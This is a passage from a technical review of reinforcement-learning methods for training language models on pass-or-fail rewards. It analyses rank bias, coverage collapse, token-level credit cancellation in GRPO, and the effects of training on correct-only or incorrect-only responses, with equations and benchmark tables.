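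It is also not certain that rank bias causes the poor results at large k. A theorem's pass@k depends on its total success probability, so if A gains more probability than B loses, pass@k for that theorem rises at every k. Losing B then does harm only if it affects other theorems, for instance because B uses a technique that a harder theorem needs. The experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this, but they do not separate rare proofs of easy theorems from theorems that are hard to prove at all.

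### When the best response first becomes rarer

A rare response can be the best one available, and learning is delayed when it becomes even less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can happen even while the expected reward rises at every step. They call it coverage collapse, where coverage measures how readily a model produces an optimal response.

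Their proof uses a single prompt and three kinds of response:

- the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/6;
- a runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε, where ε is a small number, and an initial probability of 1/3;
- at least 1/ε useless responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining 1/2.

As in the three-response example, each response has its own logit and the updates follow the exact gradient. If the model eventually gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, then at some earlier step the probability of the best response was exponentially small in 1/√ε, and the number of steps needed is at least proportional to one over that probability. The theorem applies to any ε up to 1/64 and any learning rate up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model.

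When ε is 0.0001, the explicit version of the bound implies that the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion. Even at the highest learning rate allowed, recovery takes more than 50 billion steps. Sampling from the starting model would produce the best response in six attempts on average.

At first, most of the probability lost by the useless responses goes to the runner-up, because it started out twice as likely as the best response. Once the useless responses have almost vanished, only the difference of 3ε favours the best response, and the gradient multiplies it by the best response's probability, which is now tiny. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to reach a near-perfect reward, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the collapse.

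Huang and colleagues' remedy is to measure the KL penalty from a recent copy of the model and replace that copy regularly, so the penalty can be strong without holding the model near its starting point. If each stage reached its optimum, it would multiply every response's probability by e^(ηr) and rescale the total to one, where r is the reward and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The multiplier depends only on the reward, however common or rare the response is. With η at 1, the probabilities of A, B and W go from 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 to about 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17, so B now gains by the same factor as A.

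In a milder simulated example, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. Replacing the reference every 10 steps cut this to 520 steps, and every 100 steps to 2,911.

The theorem does not directly explain the Lean results. Lean gives every valid proof the same reward, so all valid proofs count as optimal, and their total probability rises in the three-response example even as B's probability falls. Coverage collapse requires a reward that ranks one acceptable answer slightly above another, as a score for quality or brevity might. In both cases, though, the gradient scales with a response's current probability.

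### Giving difficult prompts more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions the objective itself. Supervised training maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward maximises the probability p of success. The two are related by the series

ln p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ],

in which (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term leaves p − 1, which is the expected reward minus a constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. For a prompt with p = 0.9 it is a good one, −0.10 against −0.105. For p = 0.01 it gives −0.99, when the true value is −4.6.

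The proposed method, MaxRL, restores more of the series by dividing the sum of the correct responses' gradients by the number of correct responses instead of by N, the total number of samples. In expectation, this gives the gradient of the first N terms of the series, so sampling more responses improves the objective as well as reducing noise. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward, so each advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by the mean.

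The methods differ in the weight they give to improving a prompt's success probability. The MaxRL column assumes 16 terms of the series.

| Success probability | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO weights a prompt the model nearly always solves as heavily as one it nearly always fails. MaxRL shifts weight to the difficult prompts, which determine pass@k at large k.

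But the weight is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't help a rare answer compete with a common one. In the three-response example, maximum likelihood divides all three rates by 0.65. A's rate becomes +0.250 and B's becomes −0.046, so A rises and B falls faster than before.

Models trained with MaxRL navigated mazes better with 4 samples per prompt than models trained on plain expected reward with 128. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the starting model at large k in seven of eight comparisons, and it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. Large-k performance can thus improve considerably without any correction for rank bias within a prompt, which suggests that neglect of difficult prompts is an important part of the problem.

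### How importance ratios weaken the recovery

When training makes several updates on one batch, GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that this shrinks the update for a rewarded token that has lost probability, when the update should be larger. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 since sampling, its ratio is 1/9, so its gradient is scaled down to a ninth. A rewarded token that has gained probability gets a larger update, up to the clipping limit.

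"Unlikely" here means less likely than when the token was sampled. A token whose probability has stayed at 0.01 has a ratio of 1 and gets full weight. But clipping does restrict rare tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2, GRPO stops reinforcing a rewarded token once its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach the limit because its probability would have to be 1.08.

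Wang and colleagues tested whether GRPO needs the ratio by fixing it at 1 for every token. Final accuracy was about the same, and entropy fell more slowly. Their method, ASPO, inverts the ratio for rewarded tokens and keeps the ordinary ratio for penalised ones. The rewarded token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 would therefore get a weight of 9, before a cap on extreme values. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

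| Starting model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, ASPO | Coding, GRPO | Coding, ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 53.5 | 59.3 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 65.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 65.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8 | 71.8 | not reported | not reported |

Accuracy rose in every comparison, but the evidence that ASPO recovers rare answers is mixed. Pass@64 was the same for both methods with three of the four models on AIME 2024 and rose with three of the four on AIME 2025, but both tests are small.

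Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, apply a similar idea to whole responses. Their ratio, W, is the product of a response's token ratios, and it can become very small even when no single token has changed much. If each of 1,000 tokens loses half a per cent of its probability, W is about 0.007. ReSPO replaces this ratio with one of two weights:

- (1 + W)/2 × e^(1 − W) for a rewarded response;
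- √W × e^(2 − 2√W) for a penalised response.

The weights for rewarded and penalised responses both equal 1 when W is 1. At W = 0.01, a rewarded response gets a weight of 1.36, so training keeps pushing its likelihood back up. The weight for a penalised response approaches zero as W becomes very small or very large, which stops a few extreme penalties from dominating the update.

Chen and colleagues compared ReSPO with GRPO and with VESPO, an earlier method that shrinks the weight at both extremes for rewarded and penalised responses alike. They split each batch of samples into 8, 16 or 32 successive updates. With more updates, the later ones use staler samples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

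| Model | Updates per batch | GRPO | VESPO | ReSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 28.4 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 51.2 |

The comparison with VESPO is more informative, because VESPO gives almost no weight to a rewarded response that has become much less likely. On the smaller model, VESPO still achieved most of ReSPO's gain over GRPO, so restoring that weight cannot account for much of the improvement there. On the larger model, ReSPO's lead over VESPO reached 3.2 points with 16 updates per batch. GRPO also reduces the weight of these responses less than the response-level ratio suggests, because it weights each token separately. In the 1,000-token example, each token would keep 99.5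 per cent of its weight.

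## Token-by-token measurements and the cancellation hypothesis

Most of the measurements so far add up the changes over a whole response. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported the changes token by token, and found that GRPO changes the likelihoods of tokens in correct and incorrect responses in much the same way. They think this is part of how GRPO learns. They hypothesize that when a token appears in both kinds of response, the updates that raise and lower its likelihood cancel, while tokens specific to correct responses are still reinforced.

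### Tokens that move against their advantage

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. They computed the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a GRPO step. They used the training program for both calculations, so the changes could not come from rounding differences between two programs. They counted a token as raised or lowered if its log-probability changed by more than 10⁻⁶, and as stable otherwise.

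The probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage, a mismatch Cheng and colleagues call token flipping. Correct and incorrect responses had similar shares of tokens that became more and less likely, and the changes were similar in size. If the advantage alone decided the direction, nearly every token in a correct response would have become more likely. Token flipping largely disappeared in positive-only training, so it depends on the penalties.

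Token flipping would explain why the log-likelihood of a whole response changes so little. For example, if 510 tokens in a correct response each gained 0.001 in log-likelihood and the other 490 each lost 0.001, the response would gain 0.02 in total. If all 1,000 tokens had gained 0.001, it would have gained 1.

Some flipping is unavoidable, for example when a correct and an incorrect response start with the same token. Because the threshold is low, very small changes also count as flips.

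The optimiser may also contribute. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that AdamW, the usual choice for GRPO, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. At the common setting, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of that average, so a token's probability can change because of earlier batches.

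The proportion of flipped tokens also seems to depend on the setup, since it was only 17.3 per cent with an ordinary sampler in the GSM8K experiment on training-inference mismatch.

### Why identical tokens move one another

To explain the flips, Cheng and colleagues use the same approximation as NTHR, which includes only the gradient with respect to the output matrix. Under this approximation, the gradient overlap of two tokens is the similarity of their hidden states times the similarity of their prediction errors, ⟨h, h′⟩ × ⟨e, e′⟩.

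Suppose the same token occurs in two places, with probability p in one and q in the other. Write π(v) and π′(v) for the probabilities of any other token v in the two places. Multiplying the prediction errors entry by entry and adding up gives

⟨e, e′⟩ = (1 − p)(1 − q) + Σ π(v)π′(v), summing over every other token v.

Cheng and colleagues drop the sum and keep (1 − p)(1 − q). The sum is never negative and never larger than the term they keep, so the exact value lies between one and two times theirs. In the earlier example where the model wrote "plus" twice with a probability of 0.6, their formula gives 0.16, half the exact value of 0.32, because "minus" was the only alternative both times.

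The shortened formula shows how much confidence matters:

| Probability in first place | Probability in second place | (1 − p)(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

With equally similar hidden states, two occurrences at 0.5 affect each other 2,500 times as strongly as two at 0.99.

A high-probability token's likelihood can also change mainly because of a lower-probability token in another response. Suppose the model gives "therefore" a probability of 0.99 in a correct response and 0.50 in an incorrect one, with advantages of +1 and −1 and the same hidden state. In the correct response, the word's own reward contributes +0.0001 and the penalty from the incorrect response contributes −0.005. The net effect is −0.0049, so the word becomes slightly less likely in the correct response even though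 it was rewarded there.

The prediction-error factor is usually close to zero for two different tokens, because neither context gives much probability to the other's token. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that tokens interact mainly when they are identical and the model is unsure of both. Consistent with this, they found that the factor was noticeable mainly for identical tokens, and that inner products between hidden states were mostly positive and tended to be larger for identical tokens.

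The exception is where two responses branch apart. In the earlier example, if one writes "plus" and the other writes "minus" after similar text, the factor is −0.48, which is larger in magnitude than the factor for two identical words. Such pairs may be a small share of all pairs, but they occur exactly where a correct response diverges from an incorrect one.

Two other papers support the part of the result about confidence. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured the variance of tokens' importance ratios and found that it grows roughly as (1 − p)^1.9, close to the theoretical exponent of 2. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate* (2025) reports that improbable tokens have such large gradients that they hinder the learning of probable ones. Neither paper's result addresses whether the interacting tokens must be identical.

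### Removing tokens from the update

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the tokens identified by their formula influence one another. For each candidate token, they made one update on the full batch and another that left a selected set of other tokens out of the loss. The boost rate is the share of candidates that were more probable after the full update than after the update without the selected tokens.

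Leaving out random tokens gave a boost rate of 50.2 per cent, no better than chance. Leaving out tokens that were identical to the candidate and had low confidence gave 75.0 per cent, while leaving out those that met only one of the two conditions gave 66.4 and 43.0 per cent. The average effect on the candidate's log-probability was 0.031 for tokens that met both conditions and 0.005 for random ones.

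This is good evidence that the interaction exists, but it does not show how much of the flipping in real training the interaction causes. Cheng and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the test because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient, which would hide differences between tokens. Real training uses Adam-type optimisers, so the interactions there may be larger or smaller.

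The output-layer approximation is also rough. When Cheng and colleagues updated only the output matrix, about 70 per cent of tokens moved in the same direction as in a full update, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would get right if half the tokens rise and half fall. The boost rates were nearly the same with either kind of update, so the approximation seems better at finding tokens that interact than at predicting whether a given token will become more or less likely.

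### Credit without a critic

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO distinguishes good responses from bad ones but gives every token within a response the same credit, so it reinforces filler as much as the step that solved the problem. The cancellation hypothesis is that differences in credit between tokens still appear once the updates from all the responses are added together.

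Take any direction in which the parameters could move, such as the one that makes a certain phrase more likely. Let mᵢ be how far the gradient of response i points that way, and m̄ the average of mᵢ over the group. The total push in that direction is

S = Σ Aᵢmᵢ = Σ Aᵢ(mᵢ − m̄).

The two sums are equal because the advantages add up to zero. The second sum is the covariance between advantage and mᵢ, times the number of responses. A phrase gets a positive push if it is more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones, and no push if it is equally common in both, however often it occurs.

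Suppose a group has four correct and four incorrect responses, with advantages of +1 and −1, and every occurrence of a phrase counts equally:

| Phrase or step | Occurrences in correct responses | Occurrences in incorrect responses | Push, positive-only | Push, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let us solve this step by step" | 4 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| Checking the sign of a root | 6 | 2 | +6 | +4 |
| Dropping a minus sign | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

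Positive-only training spends two fifths of its effort on the stock opening. GRPO spends none on it, and also discourages the mistake.

When several responses share an opening word for word, this is close to Sullivan and Koller's result on shared openings. They also found that such openings are very common in practice. The cancellation hypothesis extends the idea to tokens that recur in different places, where the cancellation is only approximate.

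Two other papers proposed similar ideas. *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards* (Ding, Zhang et al., April 2026) argues that gradients on frequent tokens with little bearing on the reward should cancel, and that two common mechanisms prevent this. *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma et al., June 2026) argues that the group mainly serves to prevent false penalties on the tokens of incorrect responses, rather than to estimate an average reward.

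A token can have a positive covariance without being useful. If one correct response contains a mistake that the model later corrects, and no incorrect response does, nothing cancels the reward for the mistake and it becomes more likely. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this contamination of positive credit, and propose a method that reduces the reward on tokens that look out of place. Sampling more responses should also help, since a harmful mistake will eventually appear in incorrect responses too.

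### Which tokens gain under GRPO

To check the hypothesis, Cheng and colleagues first compared GRPO with positive-only training on the same batch and from the same starting parameters. They sorted tokens by part of speech and calculated each category's share of the total gain in log-probability. With positive-only training, most of the gain went to what they call template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. With GRPO, more went to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning.

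Cancellation predicts this shift, but part of speech is a crude measure of a token's importance. A symbol can be mere formatting or a minus sign that determines the answer. The comparison also uses shares of the total, so reasoning tokens can have a larger share under GRPO than under positive-only training even if they gain less in absolute terms.

The second check estimates what each token is worth. Cheng and colleagues took equal numbers of raised and lowered tokens and sampled 256 continuations from just after each token and 256 from just before it. The value of a token is

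(success rate after the token − success rate before it) / (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. The division is needed because continuations from before the token often choose the same token again. If 60 per cent of continuations succeed after the token and 57 per cent from before it, and p is 0.7, the value is 0.03/0.3 = 0.10. The alternatives to the token must then succeed 50 per cent of the time.

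Tokens whose likelihood rose had a higher average value than tokens whose likelihood fell, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap was largest among the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. It widened as the batch size grew from 16 to 96 and as the number of responses per prompt rose to 8. It shrank or turned negative when nearly all the responses were correct or nearly all incorrect.

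The gaps are small, on the order of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With 256 continuations on each side and a success rate near one half, the estimate for a single token has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − p raises this to about 44 points at p = 0.9. Detecting such a small gap therefore requires averaging over very many tokens, and Cheng and colleagues do not say how many they used. The gap did grow steadily with the sample size, which is some evidence that it is more than noise.

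Even a well-measured gap would be weak evidence for cancellation specifically. As the identity for the three-response example showed, any correct policy-gradient method should, on average, raise the probability of tokens that lead to more reward. The value test therefore confirms that GRPO does this in practice. The hypothesis also proposes how this happens within a single batch, and changing the batch is a better way to test that.

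A comparison over whole training runs also fits the hypothesis. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares each token's log-probability before and after reinforcement learning and finds that most changes are close to zero. The signed change is still a good guide to which tokens matter, since replacing tokens chosen by it recovered the trained model's performance with fewer replacements than the other measures required. However, confident tokens have small gradients, so most changes would be small even without cancellation.

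### Keeping opposing responses together

If cancellation helps, batches that prevent it should harm training. Cheng and colleagues sample 1,024 responses in each round, eight for each of 128 prompts. The software splits these into four mini-batches of 256 and uses them one after another. It normally splits them by token count to balance the load on the processors, which spreads the responses to one prompt across several updates.

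Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and the other six have −0.577 each. The first mini-batch might contain one correct and one incorrect response, the second one correct and two incorrect, and the third the remaining three incorrect. The three updates then push an opening shared by all eight responses by +1.15, +0.58 and −1.73. These sum to zero, but the model changes between updates, so the third does not exactly undo the first two.

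The first remedy, query-preserved mini-batching, puts all the responses to a prompt in the same mini-batch. The second, reward-balanced batching, collects responses until it can select a batch in which

min(N₊, N₋) > τ × (N₊ + N₋)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Cheng and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for two models and 0.25 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold at 0.5, since the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum. Presumably they mean a batch with equal numbers.

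The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Each remedy raised the average on all three models, and combining them raised it the most. The 7.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the least informative, because the GRPO run collapsed. The other two models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points, and more than half of the 1.7-point gain came from the AMC benchmark. Query-preserved batching alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons on AIME 2024 and 2025. Cheng and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

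Query-preserved batching is the cleaner test because it uses the same responses and only changes which ones share an update. To first order, four small updates have the same total effect as one large one, so the benefit must come from what changes from one update to the next, such as the importance ratios and the clipping.

Reward balancing affects more than how tokens cancel. Even without balancing, a phrase that occurs once in every response of a complete group cancels, whatever the success rate. Balancing also discards some responses, so each update requires more sampling, and it probably selects fewer prompts on which all responses succeed or all fail. Skipping such prompts is an established technique called dynamic sampling. Cheng and colleagues left it out to save computation, so their results do not show whether reward balancing does anything beyond what dynamic sampling does.

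A harsher test put all the correct responses in some mini-batches and all the incorrect ones in others. Performance dropped substantially, as the hypothesis predicts. But it would also drop if updates made only of penalties were harmful for reasons unrelated to cancellation.

Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, found the opposite in a preliminary experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct diverged when each update combined good and bad solutions but remained stable when the two kinds alternated. However, GPT-4o had written the good solutions and the bad ones were altered copies, so the model was not learning from its own samples. The alternating run also used half the learning rate, which alone may explain its stability.

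### Training with one response per prompt

A stronger challenge comes from *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on a single response to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. A correct response is therefore never in the same update as an incorrect response to the same question. If cancellation within a prompt were essential, this method should work badly.

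One experiment compared two ways of dividing 128 responses per update when training a 1.5B DeepSeek model: 128 prompts with one response each, or 32 prompts with four each. Both used the same loss and training problems. Over 30 evaluations on AIME 2024 and 2025, the single-response method scored an average of 0.43 points higher, but over the last seven, the four-response method scored 0.22 points higher. Scores typically changed by about 0.8 points between consecutive checkpoints, so the two methods did about equally well.

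Cancellation within a prompt is therefore not necessary for good results, but the experiment does not rule out that it helps. The single-response runs covered four times as many prompts per update, which could compensate for the lack of cancellation within each prompt. Groups of four also give less opportunity for cancellation than the groups of eight in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Finally, general phrases such as "we need to find" can cancel across prompts because they occur in answers to all sorts of questions, while steps specific to one problem cannot.

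How well general phrases cancel depends on how the loss treats length. Suppose four correct responses have 400 tokens each and four incorrect ones have 600, with advantages of +1 and −1, and a filler word occurs once every 50 tokens. It occurs 8 times in each correct response and 12 times in each incorrect one:

- If every token counts equally, the filler word gets 4 × 8 − 4 × 12 = −16, while an opening tag that occurs once per response gets 4 − 4 = 0.
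- If each response's contribution is divided by its length, the filler word gets 4 × 8/400 − 4 × 12/600 = 0, while the tag gets 4/400 − 4/600 = +0.003.

Neither rule cancels the pushes on both kinds of token unless correct and incorrect responses have the same length. Fontana and colleagues prove more generally that the pushes on a shared opening cancel only if every response has the same weight. Differences in length can make the weights unequal, and so can importance ratios.

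Hu and colleagues show how much this can matter without groups. They continued training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from one checkpoint with each rule. When every token counted equally, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens after about 150 updates, and 45.3 per cent of responses hit the length limit. When each response's contribution was divided by its length, the average stayed near 2,500 tokens and 17.2 per cent hit the limit. Cheng and colleagues counted every token equally, so in their runs any common word that occurred more often in incorrect responses because these were longer would have received a net penalty.

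### Two ways for a correct response to stand still

On the cancellation hypothesis, a small gain in the likelihood of a correct response can be harmless. But a response can show the same small gain because training has pushed down its useful steps. In this invented example, a correct response contains some stock phrases and some steps that decide whether the answer is right, and the figures are changes in log-likelihood:

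| Update | Stock phrases | Deciding steps | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | +4.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| GRPO, stock phrases cancel | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GRPO, deciding steps penalised | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Both GRPO updates would count as lazy compared with positive-only training. They would also get the same score on Deng and colleagues' one-step test, even though only the last update teaches the model the wrong thing.

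Exact cancellation can leave a response's likelihood unchanged but cannot lower it. It therefore fits the muted gains that Deng and colleagues found in the two Qwen models better than the decreases they found in DeepSeek-1.5B and in search agents.

Under the covariance formula, training can also make useful steps less likely. In the earlier example, one of the two correct responses and five of the six incorrect ones shared a sentence, so the covariance is negative and the net push on that sentence is −1.15. This is reasonable judged by results, because one in six responses with the sentence succeeded, against one in two without it. But the sentence may still be a valid step in an approach that the model has not yet mastered.

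Cheng and colleagues' token values would not show this, because they depend on how well the current model continues from each token. A valid step has a low value if the model usually follows it with a mistake. GRPO can therefore make high-value tokens more likely on average, as they found, and still discourage sound reasoning that the model cannot yet complete.

NTHR gives a hint about which case is more common. It made correct responses more likely without a clear gain in accuracy, which would make sense if much of the missing likelihood belonged to tokens that did not matter. However, the training runs were short and the models were small, so the experiments could also have missed a real benefit.

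A more direct test would take the questions on which correct responses gain least and break down each response's change in likelihood by token. Someone would then judge whether the tokens that lost probability were stock phrases or valid steps, without relying on the current model's success rate. Deng and colleagues measured the responses and Cheng and colleagues measured the tokens, but neither group combined these measurements. Cheng and colleagues also studied only mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. In a search agent, the shared tokens include whole queries, and cancelling the reward for a good query is a more serious loss than cancelling it for a stock phrase.

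## Experiments that remove or reweight the incorrect answers

In the mathematics experiments by Deng and colleagues, positive-only training, which drops the penalties on incorrect responses, reached 39.84 per cent, compared with 41.14 per cent for GRPO. If those penalties hold back correct responses, dropping them should have produced a better model. The result comes from one small model and one short run, but other researchers have removed or reweighted the incorrect responses in larger models and longer runs.

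### Training on one kind of response

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, with eight responses to each. One run used only the correct responses, each with a weight of +1. Another run, negative-only training, used only the incorrect responses, each with a weight of −1. Neither run subtracted a group average. The table gives the percentage of questions solved with one sampled answer and with 256.

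| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC, 1 | AMC, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

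With one answer per question, positive-only training and GRPO both average 49.4 per cent over the three benchmarks. With 256 answers, positive-only training falls behind even the untrained model. The untrained model overtakes it at 4 answers on MATH, 8 on AMC and 16 on AIME 2025. The MATH figures are the most reliable because the other two benchmarks are much smaller.

Negative-only training raised MATH accuracy by 12.5 points without rewarding correct responses. Penalising a likely mistake shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, as with token A in the squeezing example. If the correct answer is among the more likely alternatives, its probability rises. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a question, whereas positive-only training keeps reinforcing answers to questions the model already solves. Entropy on test questions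 stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of "thinking" first. They trained it in non-thinking mode to see which method would bring out the ability it shows in thinking mode. Negative-only training reached 94.0 per cent on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9, close to the untrained model's 94.5 per cent in thinking mode. Positive-only training did not improve the model and made it significantly worse on MATH and AMC.

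Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, trains on both correct and incorrect responses but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. ResRL builds on this weighting. Weighted-REINFORCE did about as well as negative-only training or better. Zhu and colleagues also report that negative-only training noticeably degraded the model after hundreds of updates, while the weighted version did not.

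### Longer runs on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps, each containing at least 16 updates. Their baseline was DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips groups in which every response earns the same reward. The results depended heavily on the starting model:

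- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of response alone, but less than with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without any reasoning under positive-only training. Under negative-only training it made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text.

Positive-only training again lowered entropy and shortened the responses, while negative-only training kept entropy higher and lengthened them. The DeepSeek model received less reward on the training problems with negative-only training than with positive-only training, but it scored higher on the validation problems. This suggests that positive-only training overfitted the model to the training problems.

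Tang and colleagues measured exploration by counting short word sequences in the sampled responses. "Sharpening" is the share that had already appeared in earlier correct responses, and "discovery" is the share that had never appeared before. Positive-only training had the most sharpening and negative-only training the most discovery, with DAPO between them on both. Garbled text would also score very well on discovery, because the measure doesn't distinguish a new line of reasoning from nonsense.

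They also varied the balance between correct and incorrect responses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than the size of either. Validation accuracy was highest when correct responses had half the weight of incorrect ones. However, heavier penalties increased training-inference mismatch.

Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, starts by doubling the advantages of low-probability tokens in correct responses and high-probability tokens in incorrect ones, then returns them to normal over 200 steps. Both changes keep entropy up. On the three models, A3PO's average accuracy across five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's. They also ran Weighted-REINFORCE, which beat DAPO by about 1 point on each model. They chose the best checkpoint of every run using the same five benchmarks, so the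 absolute scores are probably a little high.

### Gradient mass

The runs described so far differ both in which responses they use and in how strongly they train on each question. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) separate these two factors in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, and training gives each correct response a weight w⁺ and each incorrect one a penalty w⁻, then the positive gradient mass is p × w⁺ and the negative gradient mass is (1 − p) × w⁻. The next table gives both masses for a hard prompt and an easy one. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

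| Method | Positive, p = 0.1 | Negative, p = 0.1 | Positive, p = 0.9 | Negative, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MaxRL | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive-only, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Negative-only, weight −1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL have equal positive and negative mass on every prompt. Positive-only training puts nine times as much mass on the easy prompt as on the hard one, which would help explain why it does so badly when many attempts are allowed. Weighted-REINFORCE is nearly balanced on the easy prompt, but on the hard one its negative mass is 90 times its positive mass.

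With unlimited samples, training on only the correct or only the incorrect responses would not change the direction of a prompt's update. The log-likelihood gradients average to zero over everything the model might write, because the probabilities sum to one. The correct responses' contribution to that average is therefore equal and opposite to the incorrect responses' contribution, so rewarding correct responses moves the parameters in the same direction as penalising incorrect ones. In the group of 20 used earlier to explain rank bias, positive-only training gave 35 per cent of GRPO's update, and negative-only training would give the other 65 per cent.

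Real groups are small, and there the choice matters. With rewards of 1 and 0 and an average reward of r̄, the positive-only update splits into two parts:

Σ rᵢgᵢ = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)gᵢ + r̄ Σ gᵢ.

The first part is the Dr. GRPO update. The second part raises the likelihood of every sampled response in a group, correct or not. Its effect mostly cancels across groups, and with groups of eight it supplies only an eighth of the average update.

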